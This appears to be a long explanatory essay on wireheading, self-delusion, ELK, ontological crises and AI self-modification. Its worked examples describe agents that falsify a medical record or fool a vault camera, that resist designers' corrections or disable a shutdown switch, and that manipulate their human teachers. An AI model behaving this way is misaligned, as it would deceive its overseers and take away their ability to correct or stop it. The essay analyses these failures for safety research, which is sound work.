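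An agent in a deterministic world also has no reason to observe it, as Hibbard notes. If the chance of a flip in the first example were zero, a trained agent could calculate r correctly forever without observing anything. It would be indifferent between the box and the world, so its choice would depend on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. This does no harm while the model is exactly right, but if the model contains a small error, an agent that has stopped observing will not discover it. Occasionally returning to the training function would give the agent a reason to check.

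The agent's actions also don't affect the environment in either example, a simplification Hibbard made to keep the mathematics simple. If the agent in the second example could stop s from changing, it would no longer have to guess, and its average utility would rise from 0.875 to 1. It would be right about the world, but it would have made its task easier by changing the world. Neither example lets an agent rewrite its own utility function, a case Hibbard treats separately.

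The design also depends on an accurate model. Hibbard accepts this in his 2013 note, but replies that a bad model causes serious failures much simpler than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

The reply is fair for errors that soon become obvious, but an error about the agent's own senses can be harder to notice. Suppose a robot never removes the photograph after covering its camera with it. The robot then sees only "clean" afterwards, which is what it would see whether the photograph hides the floor or cleans it. If the robot concludes that the photograph cleans the floor, covering the camera has high utility even for a model-based agent. The agent in Hibbard's first world avoided this kind of mistake because it turned the box off again and found that the sequence had continued in the meantime.

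### The experience machine

Philosophers have long discussed a similar choice for people. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a machine that could give a person any experience, such as writing a great novel, by stimulating their brain while they floated in a tank. The person would choose the experiences beforehand and, once inside, believe they were real. Nozick thought we would not plug in for life, because something matters to us besides how life feels from the inside. "We care about what is actually the case," he wrote in 1989. He added that few of us would want our children to have happy lives that depended on deceptions they never detected.

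A reinforcement-learning agent would plug itself into a delusion box, since the box would give it the maximum reward at every step. An agent with a model-based utility function would refuse if its utility depended on something that would be neglected while it was plugged in. A cleaning robot, for example, would make the decision beforehand, using a model in which it lies in the box and nobody sweeps. It would refuse even though, once plugged in, it might believe that the floor was spotless and compute a high utility. This protects the robot only from boxes that it recognises. If someone plugged it in without its knowledge, its model would be wrong from then on.

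The comparison is limited because Nozick thinks contact with reality is important in itself, whether or not we desire it, while a model-based agent needs such contact only to help produce outcomes with high utility. Nozick also imagines a "result machine", which brings about in the world whatever results a person would have produced. He finds it disturbing that such machines would live our lives for us. A cleaning robot whose utility depended only on the state of the floor would lose no utility if a result machine did the cleaning.

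Nozick's conclusion about people remains disputed. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, explains that Nozick relies on readers to find it intuitive that plugging in would not be best for a person, and gives no argument for the claim. Some critics attribute our reluctance to plug in to an irrational preference for the status quo. As evidence, they note that many people who imagine learning they are already in the machine say they would not want to leave. The objection matters less for artificial agents, because their designers choose the utility function and need not discover what is good for the agent.

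### Utility functions for universal agents

Hibbard's agent settles on one model, whereas AIXI considers every program that fits its history. Several researchers have tried to keep all of those programs while replacing AIXI's reward with a more general goal. For instance, *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009) used a utility function that took a complete sequence of perceptions as input.

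Heinisch (2012), in *universal agents and utility functions*, proposed assigning a value to every possible future history. Designers then have to define the goal in advance, which Heinisch considered strictly harder and strictly safer than giving rewards. One commenter objected that an agent with only sensory data still has to distinguish real utility from apparent utility.

Mennen (2012) raised a similar objection in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*. A utility function over histories could penalise actions that look like tampering, but the agent would exploit any gap in the penalties. Mennen therefore defined utility over the program q that runs the world and the agent's actions, since together these determine everything that happens. The agent averages this utility over all the programs that fit its history, using AIXI's weights.

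Mennen's agent can behave quite differently from Hibbard's. Suppose a robot assigns 51% probability to a model in which a floor polish is harmless and 49% to one in which it is poisonous. Hibbard's construction keeps only the more probable model, so the robot would use the polish. Mennen's agent would consider both models and probably not use it.

Mennen wrote that this formulation left no danger of wireheading. This is plausible if the utility function ignores the agent's observations and depends on the rest of the world. But such a function would have to identify clean floors, or whatever the designers cared about, in every program that might describe the world. Mennen did not explain how to write such a function.

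Some utility functions also leave an agent with no best course of action. In Mennen's example, an agent that first presses a button at step n gets a utility of 1 − 1/n, and one that never presses it gets 0. Waiting one more step is always better, so the agent waits forever and gets 0. Mennen avoids this by requiring utility to be bounded and continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future can make only a small difference. Hibbard's discounted sums meet this condition. With γ = 0.9, everything after step 100 adds less than 0.0003 to the total.

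Wyeth and Hutter treat this approach more rigorously. Their proof that an optimal policy exists also relies on continuity, and they describe their framework as general enough to include the earlier proposals of Hibbard, Mennen and Orseau. They also address histories that end, which the earlier proposals had largely left out. A general utility function needs a rule for these histories because some of the programs that AIXI considers eventually stop producing observations.

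They illustrate this with a dangerous environment. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time it has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ. If ending means death, with no further reward, always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3 and always choosing action 1 is worth 1, so the agent should choose action 1.

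Wyeth and Hutter also consider another interpretation, in which the agent's hypothesis makes no further predictions and the agent assumes the worst possible continuation. The lowest reward in this environment is 1, so the agent expects at least 1 per step even after the predictions stop. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent should take the risk, whereas under the first interpretation it should not. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that a lack of further predictions usually corresponds to death, and they do not think that ignorance by itself justifies assuming the worst.

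Their existence theorem does not show whether an agent will deceive itself. A discounted sum of rewards is also a continuous utility function, so the theorem covers both agents that would use the delusion box and agents that would not.

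## Matching a goal to something in a learned model

In the first of Hibbard's small worlds, the goal refers to "the environment variable that is not observed". The designers write this description before the agent has learned anything, and it happens to fit exactly one variable in the learned model. If the model had two unobserved variables, or none, the agent would have no usable goal.

Realistic goals require much more. Hibbard's example is a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent must find John Smith, and then his health, in a model that nobody has seen yet. Hibbard assumes that some algorithm can do this. He does not describe one, but he points to research on recognising people and objects. If the algorithm finds no match, the agent either fails or keeps learning in case it finds one later.

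### Missing, ambiguous and wrong matches

A goal may have no match in the model because the agent learned the model to predict observations, and representing health may not have helped with that. A hospital robot that sees only corridors and beds could predict nearly everything it sees by tracking which beds are occupied. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) classifies learned models by what their internal state is for, such as prediction, planning or memory, and each purpose determines what the state keeps and discards. A missing match is at least easy to notice, since the agent cannot compute its utility without one.

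An ambiguous match is harder to deal with. The model may contain two John Smiths. It may also contain several things that people call health, such as freedom from disease and life expectancy, and a treatment can improve one while worsening another. A more flexible matching algorithm makes this worse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that if any function may translate a neural network's internal state into an algorithm's variables, then under mild conditions every network counts as carrying out every algorithm. In experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. So a matching algorithm must be restricted, for example to linear functions, but the restriction may exclude the right match.

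The most dangerous case is a single, clear match to the wrong thing. Suppose the model contains both Smith's health and his medical record, which is right 95% of the time. Smith has a 0.6 chance of being healthy next month, or 0.8 if the robot brings him his medicine. The robot only has time to either bring the medicine or edit the record to read "healthy".

| Action | Expected utility if the goal matches his health | Expected utility if the goal matches his record |
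|---|---|---|
| Bring the medicine | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77 |
| Edit the record | 0.6 | 1 |

With the wrong match, the robot edits the record without deceiving itself. Its model may correctly show that Smith is ill, and the robot computes utility from the state of the world, as Hibbard recommends. Everitt and Hutter's argument that such an agent gains nothing from self-delusion still holds, but it does not rule out this edit, because the record is a file on the hospital's computer and not part of the robot's senses. The original problem recurs in a different form, because the robot values a report that it can falsify.

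This mistake would be easy to make. Designers would probably test the match on cases they could check. If the record was right on all 200 days they looked at, the record and John Smith's actual health would pass the test equally well. The record might even look like the better match, since it contains the words "John Smith" and "healthy".

### De Blanc's translation between models

Even a good match may not last, because an agent that keeps learning may replace its model with one that lacks the variable the goal referred to. De Blanc called this an "ontological crisis" in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An ontology here is the set of states and things that a model deals with. For example, an agent that knows classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics,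 in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer has an obvious meaning.

AIXI does not have this problem, because its goal concerns only its observations, and the set of possible observations stays the same whatever it learns. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that designers want. Designers face a trade-off, since a goal defined on observations encourages the agent to falsify them, but a goal defined on a model can lose its meaning when the model improves.

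De Blanc's solution is to translate the states of the new model into states of the old one. Both models have a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, and a matrix A gives the probabilities of what the agent's sensors show in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. A map φ turns each new state s into a probability distribution over old states, so the old utility function u₀ gives the new state the utility

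u₁(s) = Σ φ(s₀ | s) u₀(s₀), summing over old states s₀

To find φ, de Blanc also introduces a map φ⁻¹ from old states to new ones, which need not be an exact inverse. A program then looks for the pair of maps that brings these matrices as close together as possible:

φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ and φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ ≈ T₀ˣ, for every action x

A₀φ ≈ A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀

The first condition means that the agent can translate a new state into the old model, predict there what an action will do, translate the result back, and get roughly what the new model predicts. The last two mean that translation should preserve what the sensors show. The program measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and large when one gives little probability to what the other expects. (The formula printed in the paper adds an extra map to the sensor terms, which fits neither the text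 nor the sizes of the matrices.)

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. The agent can step left or right, and it sees whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best translation from ten runs of the program was:

| Square in the new model | Square in the old model | Utility |
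|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The agent should still stand at the right end, which matches intuition. If its goal had been to stand on the second square, the new second square would have had a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5.

The translation is only approximate. In the new model, a step right from the middle square always leads to square 4. If the agent makes the same prediction through the old model, it gives square 4 a probability of only 0.36, because the agent may already have been one step from the end. The penalty for this mismatch is log₂(1/0.36), or about 1.5 bits. Some penalties of this kind are unavoidable because no four-square model can reproduce a five-square corridor exactly.

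De Blanc called the method ad hoc and hoped mainly to interest others in the problem. The method applies only to finite models that share the same actions and sensor readings, and the calculation becomes intractable for large models. Even with this tiny corridor, the program sometimes settled on inferior translations.

The sensor conditions can also produce the wrong match described above. Suppose the robot sees only Smith's record, and its old model has two states, "healthy" and "ill", in which the record is right 99% of the time. The new model represents the record separately and includes a state in which Smith is ill but someone has changed the record to "healthy". If φ translates this state as "ill", the penalty is about 6.6 bits, because the old model gives the reading "healthy" a probability of only 0.01 when Smith is ill. If φ translates it as "healthy", the penalty is about 0.01 bits.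 The conditions on actions might outweigh this difference if sick and healthy patients responded differently in ways the robot could see. Otherwise, the falsified state gets a utility close to 1.

### The diamond in the vault

De Blanc's agent has two small models that a person can read, but in a neural network, nobody knows beforehand which parts of the internal state represent what. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train such a network to reveal what it represents about things that people cannot see.

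Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes the camera's video so far and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show. The system searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these plans may replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, but the predictor must still represent the tampering somehow to predict the video correctly. The researchers therefore add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

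The intended reporter is a direct translator. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, for instance, the direct translator checks whether any point inside the room contains the diamond. But training might instead produce a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the plan and the predicted video.

| Event | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data? |
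|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | Diamond | No | Yes | No, because people cannot label it correctly |

The direct translator is the right match for an agent with a model-based utility function. The human simulator is like the medical record, except that the agent can falsify a person's belief instead of a document. An agent that maximised the human simulator's answers would have a reason to fool the camera.

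The two reporters give the same answers on all the training data, so they get the same score, and it is not obvious which one training will produce. Mistakes by the people labelling the data favour the human simulator. If they mislabel 10 videos out of 10,000, the human simulator can reproduce all 10 mistakes and score higher than the direct translator, whose correct answers on those videos are marked wrong.

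Christiano and colleagues considered several remedies. One is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the results. This covers tricks that an observer would miss, but not tricks that rely on physics no human understands. Another is to penalise complicated reporters, since the human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, while the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. However, the dictionary may have to grow with the predictor, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so with a large enough predictor the penalty could favour the human simulator.

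They also tried penalising reporters that wait for the predicted video, since the diamond's location should be available earlier in the calculation. Their counterexample is a thief who first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it is safe is not yet settled. A reporter that answers as early as possible could say "yes" at that point.

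The researchers wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected a proposal if they found even one plausible counterexample. A method that fails this test might still work in practice. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a later proposal that compares pairs of worlds with identical video, in which the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers differ.

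Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved two results about training with feedback. They consider agents that always choose the best action for their goal, even when conditions change. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the pattern of mistakes is learnable, every such agent will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, the agent may still simulate the evaluator, as long as the training method does not favor any agent over others that perform equally well.

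The second result rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that simulators are likely. It also does not cover methods that use the agent's internals to favour one kind of reporter over another, which Friedl and colleagues suggest using to provide feedback. Other researchers are still working on training by feedback. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a language model with evaluators of varying quality and telling it how good each one is, in the hope that it will later answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This depends on the model generalising correctly to an evaluator it has never had.

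### The pointers problem

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. If the variables differ, a reporter may have no correct answer to give. John Wentworth considers this case in *The Pointers Problem*. People care about things such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. People's models represent these things as latent variables, which are variables that nobody observes directly. Human values are therefore functions of latent variables in human models, and some of those variables may not correspond to anything in the world.

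Wentworth gives the example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy, and would not be satisfied with merely believing that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI system should do to help. The system could use the person's model, in which the goal has a clear meaning, but that model predicts the world badly. If it uses a more accurate model instead, the goal may have no meaning.

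Most human concepts are probably easier to match to something in a learned model than ghosts are. Wentworth notes that even an alien could recognise trees as a repeating pattern, because examining one tree helps to predict what others are like. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) turns this idea into a theorem. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each agent has a latent variable that explains the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so that once its value is known, X₁ provides no further information about X₂. Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, exactly when X₁ alone determines her variable and X₂ alone does too.

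For part of the proof, Bob can use X₁ as his latent variable, because once X₁ is known, it provides no further information about X₂. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁. By the same argument, it must also be a function of X₂.

The temperature of a gas approximately meets these conditions. A small part of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature precisely, and once the temperature is known, distant parts provide almost no further information about each other. This suggests that de Blanc's agent could, in principle, have kept its goal when it changed its physics. The theorem also allows for small errors. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats the process. The two results usually agree, and Wentworth and Lorell calculate that knowing the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits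 of uncertainty about the first result. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

John Smith's health fits less well. If X₁ is the way he walks and X₂ is a blood test, neither alone determines how healthy he is. His medical record fits perfectly if the hospital keeps two identical copies, since each copy determines what the record says. So a concept that is easy to translate may be the wrong one. The theorem also shows only that a translation exists, and someone still has to find it.

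### What researchers can read from trained models

Researchers can already read simple physical quantities from learned environment models, usually called world models. The standard tool is a probe, a small program trained to predict a known quantity from a model's internal state. *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports probes that located a robot's gripper to within about 26 mm and an object to within about 22 mm, using states the world model had predicted. The probes were about as accurate on these states as on states computed from actual observations.

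Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three kinds of world model on simple tasks such as swinging up a pole attached to a cart. They compared each probe's error with that of a probe trained on shuffled answers. The error was 0–7% of that baseline for positions in most conditions, and 3–22% for velocities. Velocities were harder to read when the model learned from images, since a single image does not show how fast anything is moving.

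The number of known examples that a probe needs also matters, because designers may be able to check only a few. *PhyLatent* (2026) scores probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. On a task involving a cube, probes of an existing model called LeWM scored 0.744 with all the training examples but only 0.268 with 1% of them. Probes of a new model scored 0.874 and 0.610. The new model may have done better partly because it was trained on related physical quantities.

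A readable state may not be good enough for planning. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026), probes of four models on a block-pushing task all had an R² of about 0.9, but the models' success rates ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a similar gap on a navigation task, where its model, LeWM, planned worse than a rival whose internal state was no easier to read.

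This matters for Hibbard's design because his agent chooses between futures that its model predicts. LeWM is a fairly close analogue, since it learns without rewards and uses its model to plan only afterwards. In the test by Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, it scored 757 on the cart task when it received exact positions and velocities, but 151 when it learned from images. With images, its predictions of its own internal state were good for ten steps, but the swing takes more than thirty. Agents trained on rewards did much better from images, even though their models predicted poorly. When the researchers made one of these agents plan with its model alone, its score on this task fell sharply. A high score from a reward-trained agent is therefore weak evidence that its model could support a model-based utility function.

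Two recent systems perform a version of the matching that Hibbard assumed. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) trains a world model to turn a written instruction into target states within the model. The trained model did better than systems that used a separate vision-language model to score progress, even when those systems planned with a perfect simulator. *Grounded World Model* (2026) describes a system that predicts an internal representation of future video and measures how closely that representation matches a text description of the goal. If this system guarded the vault, it would give a real diamond and a perfect fake the same score, because the two would look identical on video.

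Probes could make the same mistake. In these experiments, researchers knew the true positions and trained the probes on them. For the vault, they could train only on cases that people could check, and in all of those the diamond is where it appears to be. A probe with an R² of 1 on those cases might be reading the diamond's actual location, or only where the camera shows it.

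## Whether an agent would rewrite its own utility function

If the matching works, the hospital robot's goal refers to John Smith's health itself, and the robot gains nothing by editing his medical record. But if the robot can modify its own code, it could instead replace its utility function with one that equals 1 whatever happens to Smith, and never bring him medicine again.

### Omohundro's argument

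Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all advanced systems would avoid this shortcut. He uses "drive" for a tendency that a system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it, and one such drive is to protect the utility function from modification. An agent judges a change to its goal by the goal it already has, and the change usually looks bad because the agent would then work towards something else. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) argues that a chess robot would resist being reprogrammed to play checkers as well, because it would end up playing less chess.

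Omohundro also expected systems to guard against corruption of whatever measures their utility. The delusion box suggests that this claim is too broad. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner uses the box to falsify its reward without changing its utility function. Keeping a goal unchanged therefore does not prevent self-delusion if the goal favours it.

### A machine that must prove its rewrites

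The Gödel machine turns Omohundro's informal argument into a rule of operation, although it came first. As Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes it, the machine starts with two programs. One deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, the utility function and whatever the designers know about the environment. It generates candidate rewrites together with proofs, until one of the proofs ends in a statement of this form:

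u(switch to the rewrite at time t) > u(keep searching at time t)

The machine then runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the inequality covers everything the machine might find if it kept searching. Suppose a rewrite would raise the machine's expected utility from 50 to 60, but further searching would raise it to 70, even after the delay. The machine could not prove the inequality, so it would keep searching. Schmidhuber concludes that if the machine's axioms are consistent, every rewrite it makes is globally optimal in this sense. The machine doesn't have to calculate either side exactly. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the few steps the change takes.

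A Gödel machine can change its utility function, but only after proving that the new one is better according to the old one. A function that always equals 1 would normally fail this test. However, the test does not guarantee that the machine stays intelligent. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which the best policy is to repeat one action forever, as fast as possible, to stimulate a pleasure centre. There, the machine might delete most of its software because doing so is better according to its original utility function.

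Requiring proofs also makes the machine ignore improvements it cannot prove, and Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe a related difficulty for agents that reason about their own successors in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. A consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent cannot easily show that a successor with the same axioms will prove only true statements. If its rules for trusting successors are too weak, the agent will reject obviously good changes, but if they are too strong, they become inconsistent and the agent may approve obviously bad ones.

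### Hibbard's Proposition 4

Hibbard leaves out the search for proofs and assumes that the agent can compare all its possible replacements directly. A policy is a rule that says what the agent does after each history. In Hibbard's version, a policy π returns both an action a′ and the policy π′ that the agent will use next:

π(h) = ⟨a′, π′⟩

The value of a policy is then

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ v(π′, ha′)

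v(π, ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) v(π, hao), summing over observations o

The same u appears at every step. If the agent gave itself a new utility function, it would behave differently from then on, and these equations would score the new behaviour by the old function. The agent itself is the policy π*, which always picks the best combination:

π*(h) = argmax v(π, ha), over all actions a and policies π

If several combinations tie for the highest value and one of them keeps π*, the agent keeps π*. Proposition 4 states that after every history h there is some action a for which π*(h) = ⟨a, π*⟩, so the agent never replaces itself.

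The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history h the agent does switch, taking action a′ and adopting another policy π′. This combination must be strictly better than every combination that keeps π*, including the one with the same action:

v(π′, ha′) > v(π*, ha′)

Both sides are averages over the next observation, with the same probabilities ρ(o | ha′). One average can exceed the other only if it is higher for at least one observation o. Write h′ for the history ha′o that ends in this observation. Then

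v(π′, h′) > v(π*, h′)

Now let ⟨a″, π″⟩ be what π′ chooses after h′, and ⟨b, σ⟩ what π* chooses. By the first equation for v, each side equals u(h′) plus γ times the value of that choice. Cancelling u(h′) and γ leaves

v(π″, h′a″) > v(σ, h′b)

But π* chooses the combination with the highest value, and ⟨a″, π″⟩ was one of its options. This is a contradiction, so the agent never switches. Intuitively, a replacement could help only by making a better choice later, and the original agent would already make the best choice then.

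Each of Hibbard's assumptions is necessary for some part of this argument. The discount must be constant, because otherwise the agent may later prefer a different action from the one it planned. Suppose a robot always gives weight 1 to the current day, 0.5 to the next day and 0.45 to the day after that. It can finish a poor job tomorrow, with a utility of 0.8, or a good job the day after, with a utility of 1. Today the good job is worth 0.45 and the poor one 0.40, so the robot plans to do the good job. Tomorrow, the poor job will be worth 0.8 and the good one only 0.5. The robot would therefore gain today by rewriting its policy so that it could not choose the poor job tomorrow. With a constant γ of 0.9, the good job is worth more on both days, so the robot has no reason to rewrite its policy.

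The environment must also be unable to read the agent's program. If it can, it may respond differently depending on the agent's policy, and the two averages in the proof no longer use the same probabilities. Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, studied environments with this read-only access. Their Simpleton Gambit offers the agent an enormous reward for disabling itself, and an agent that maximises utility would accept. LessWrong points out that an agent that is wrong about the offer does very badly, because it can no longer do anything else. *Rational agents have universal drives* gives a more ordinary example, in which a very poor system takes money from a marketer to start promoting the marketer's products. The marketer would presumably want to check the system's code before paying.

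The environment must also be unable to write to the program, since it could then replace the agent regardless of what the agent chose. Finally, the agent must change itself only for a strict improvement, so ties go to π*. Hibbard considers this reasonable because a change that brings no benefit is not worth the effort. Schmidhuber allows a looser version of the Gödel machine that rewrites itself once it has proved that the change will do no harm.

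The proof does not depend on how the agent computes u, and Hibbard notes that the proposition is not specific to model-based utility functions. It therefore also applies to a reinforcement learner that uses a delusion box, which would keep its utility function and go on using the box. The proposition adds to Hibbard's remedy by showing that an agent with no reason to delude itself will not acquire one by changing its utility function or its discount.

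Hibbard argues that the agent can still improve its predictions, even though ρ also stays the same in the proposition's equations. An agent cannot use its present model to judge whether a different model would predict better. It has to look back and see which model best explains its history, and this learning happens outside the choice between policies. The framework also leaves out the agent's hardware, which Hibbard thinks an agent might well want to change, for instance by adding computing power or better sensors.

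### Three ways to value a changed future

Hibbard's equations always use the present utility function and take the agent's changed behaviour into account. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines what happens without one or both of these features. Its example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit, instead of a move, a command that sets its utility function to 1 in all circumstances. Whether the agent would submit the command depends on how it evaluates the future.

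In their model, the agent chooses an ordinary action and its next utility function at every step. This deliberately overestimates what most agents could do to themselves. Let u be the agent's present utility function, uₖ the function it will have after k steps, and hₖ the history at that point. E_present is an average over futures in which the agent keeps following its present policy, and E_actual is an average over futures in which it follows whatever policy it then has. The three values, summed over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, are

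Hedonistic: E_present [Σ γᵏ⁻¹ uₖ(hₖ)]

Ignorant: E_present [Σ γᵏ⁻¹ u(hₖ)]

Realistic: E_actual [Σ γᵏ⁻¹ u(hₖ)]

Suppose a cleaning robot has a utility of 1 after each step that leaves the floor clean, and 0 otherwise. Sweeping leaves the floor clean 80% of the time. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 10, so sweeping forever has an expected value of 8. The robot can instead sweep once more while switching to a utility function that always equals 1. After the switch it has no reason to prefer one action to another, and we assume it stands still, which leaves the floor clean 10% of the time.

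| Agent | Value of keeping u | Value of switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Realistic | 8 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 1.7 | Keeps u |

The hedonistic robot scores the future with the function it will have by then, so switching to the constant function gives it the maximum utility. Everitt and colleagues prove that always choosing this function is optimal for such an agent after any history. Correctly predicting that it would stop sweeping would not change the robot's choice, because the new function would still give the dirty floor a utility of 1. In the worst case, such an agent ends up caring only about its own survival, which would make it hard to stop. It might instead be indifferent to being switched off.

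The ignorant robot scores the future with its present utility function but assumes that it will keep sweeping even if it rewrites that function. Rewriting it therefore appears to make no difference, so the robot may or may not do it. According to Everitt and colleagues, designers typically build this kind of agent when they treat it as separate from its environment. An agent can also modify itself through physical damage, as when a Mars rover changes its future policy by driving into a rock and damaging its computer.

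Only the realistic robot predicts that switching would leave the floor dirty and counts this as a loss. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions by its original utility function. The theorem covers only situations that the agent's own actions can lead to, so a robot that never goes upstairs might still harmlessly delete its instructions for cleaning the upper floor. Designers do not have to penalise self-modification, so the agent can still make useful changes, such as speeding up its code.

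Hibbard's value function is equivalent to the realistic one, but Everitt and colleagues point out that his proposition is weaker than their theorem. His proposition shows that one optimal policy never modifies itself, whereas their theorem shows that all optimal policies are essentially non-modifying, however the agent breaks ties. The theorem matters more for safety because it covers every optimal policy the agent might follow. They add that Hibbard's statement would hold for ignorant agents too. In the table, the ignorant robot values both options at 8, so a rule that ties go to the present policy would stop it from switching, even though it does not know that switching is harmful.

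The theorem does not protect the utility function's inputs. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic chess agent would refuse to set its utility to 1, but might still alter the chess program so that it reports wins. Their proof also assumes that the agent plans perfectly and knows how each modification will affect it. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the guarantee fails without perfect rationality. If an agent sometimes chooses suboptimal actions, has slightly wrong values, uses an inaccurate model or discounts incorrectly, self-modification can make its performance deteriorate exponentially and gradually misalign it even if it started out aligned. If errors in each rewrite reduced performance by 1%, for instance, 100 rewrites would leave about 37% of the original performance.

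Some philosophers doubt that rationality gives an agent any reason to keep its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent that abandons a goal is not failing to take the means to its ends, because the goal is no longer one of its ends. This is a serious objection to the idea that any rational agent must preserve its goals, but it is weaker when applied to the realistic robot, whose designers built it to choose by its present function. Judged by that function at the moment of choice, the switch would lose 6.3 units of utility, and the robot's lack of regret afterward would not change that.

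### The cost of a stable goal

A realistic agent protects its utility function whether or not the function is right. Suppose the cleaning robot's designers mistakenly defined a clean floor as one with no visible dirt, so the robot always sweeps the dirt under the carpet. This scores 10 under its current function. With a corrected function, the robot would remove the dirt properly and leave the visible floor clean 80% of the time. That future scores only 8 under the current function, so the robot would give up almost 2 units of utility to prevent the correction, even though the designers would never get a properly cleaned floor without it.

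The theorem covers only changes that the agent makes, but Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent to resist its designers' changes for the same reason. They call this a problem of corrigibility, an agent's willingness to accept correction. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, likewise argues that an agent with most kinds of values would act to prevent any further update to them. He considers the problem worse when an agent learns its values while operating, because its current values then have many chances to influence what it learns. Everitt and colleagues add that if learning changes the utility function, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. It may also stop exploring, since exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

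Hibbard's first design could run into this problem too, because its agent switches from a training function to a mature one at step M. A realistic agent that valued only exploration would have a reason to prevent the switch. The designers could avoid this by writing both phases as one function of the history, which rewards exploration up to step M and the mature goal afterwards. The agent would then plan for the switch from the beginning. But this works only for changes the designers can describe in advance, so it doesn't cover correcting a mistake they have not yet noticed.

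An agent may still accept a correction if refusing is worse. *Rational agents have universal drives* gives the threat of shutdown as an example. If the designers would otherwise switch the cleaning robot off and let the floor stay dirty, refusing is worth 0 and accepting is worth 8. The robot would accept, but it would do better to disable the switch if it could. Other designs are meant to remove the conflict, either by making redefinition of the utility function a planned part of the agent's operation or by having the agent accept updates to its reward function.

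## People as the reward generator: Hibbard's two designs

When people supply an agent's reward, the agent can increase it by influencing them. Hutter warned in a 2005 book, and in almost the same words in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, that sufficiently intelligent agents may psychologically manipulate or threaten their human "teachers". He considered this a general problem that successful AI would cause, since any intelligence superior to ours could manipulate us.

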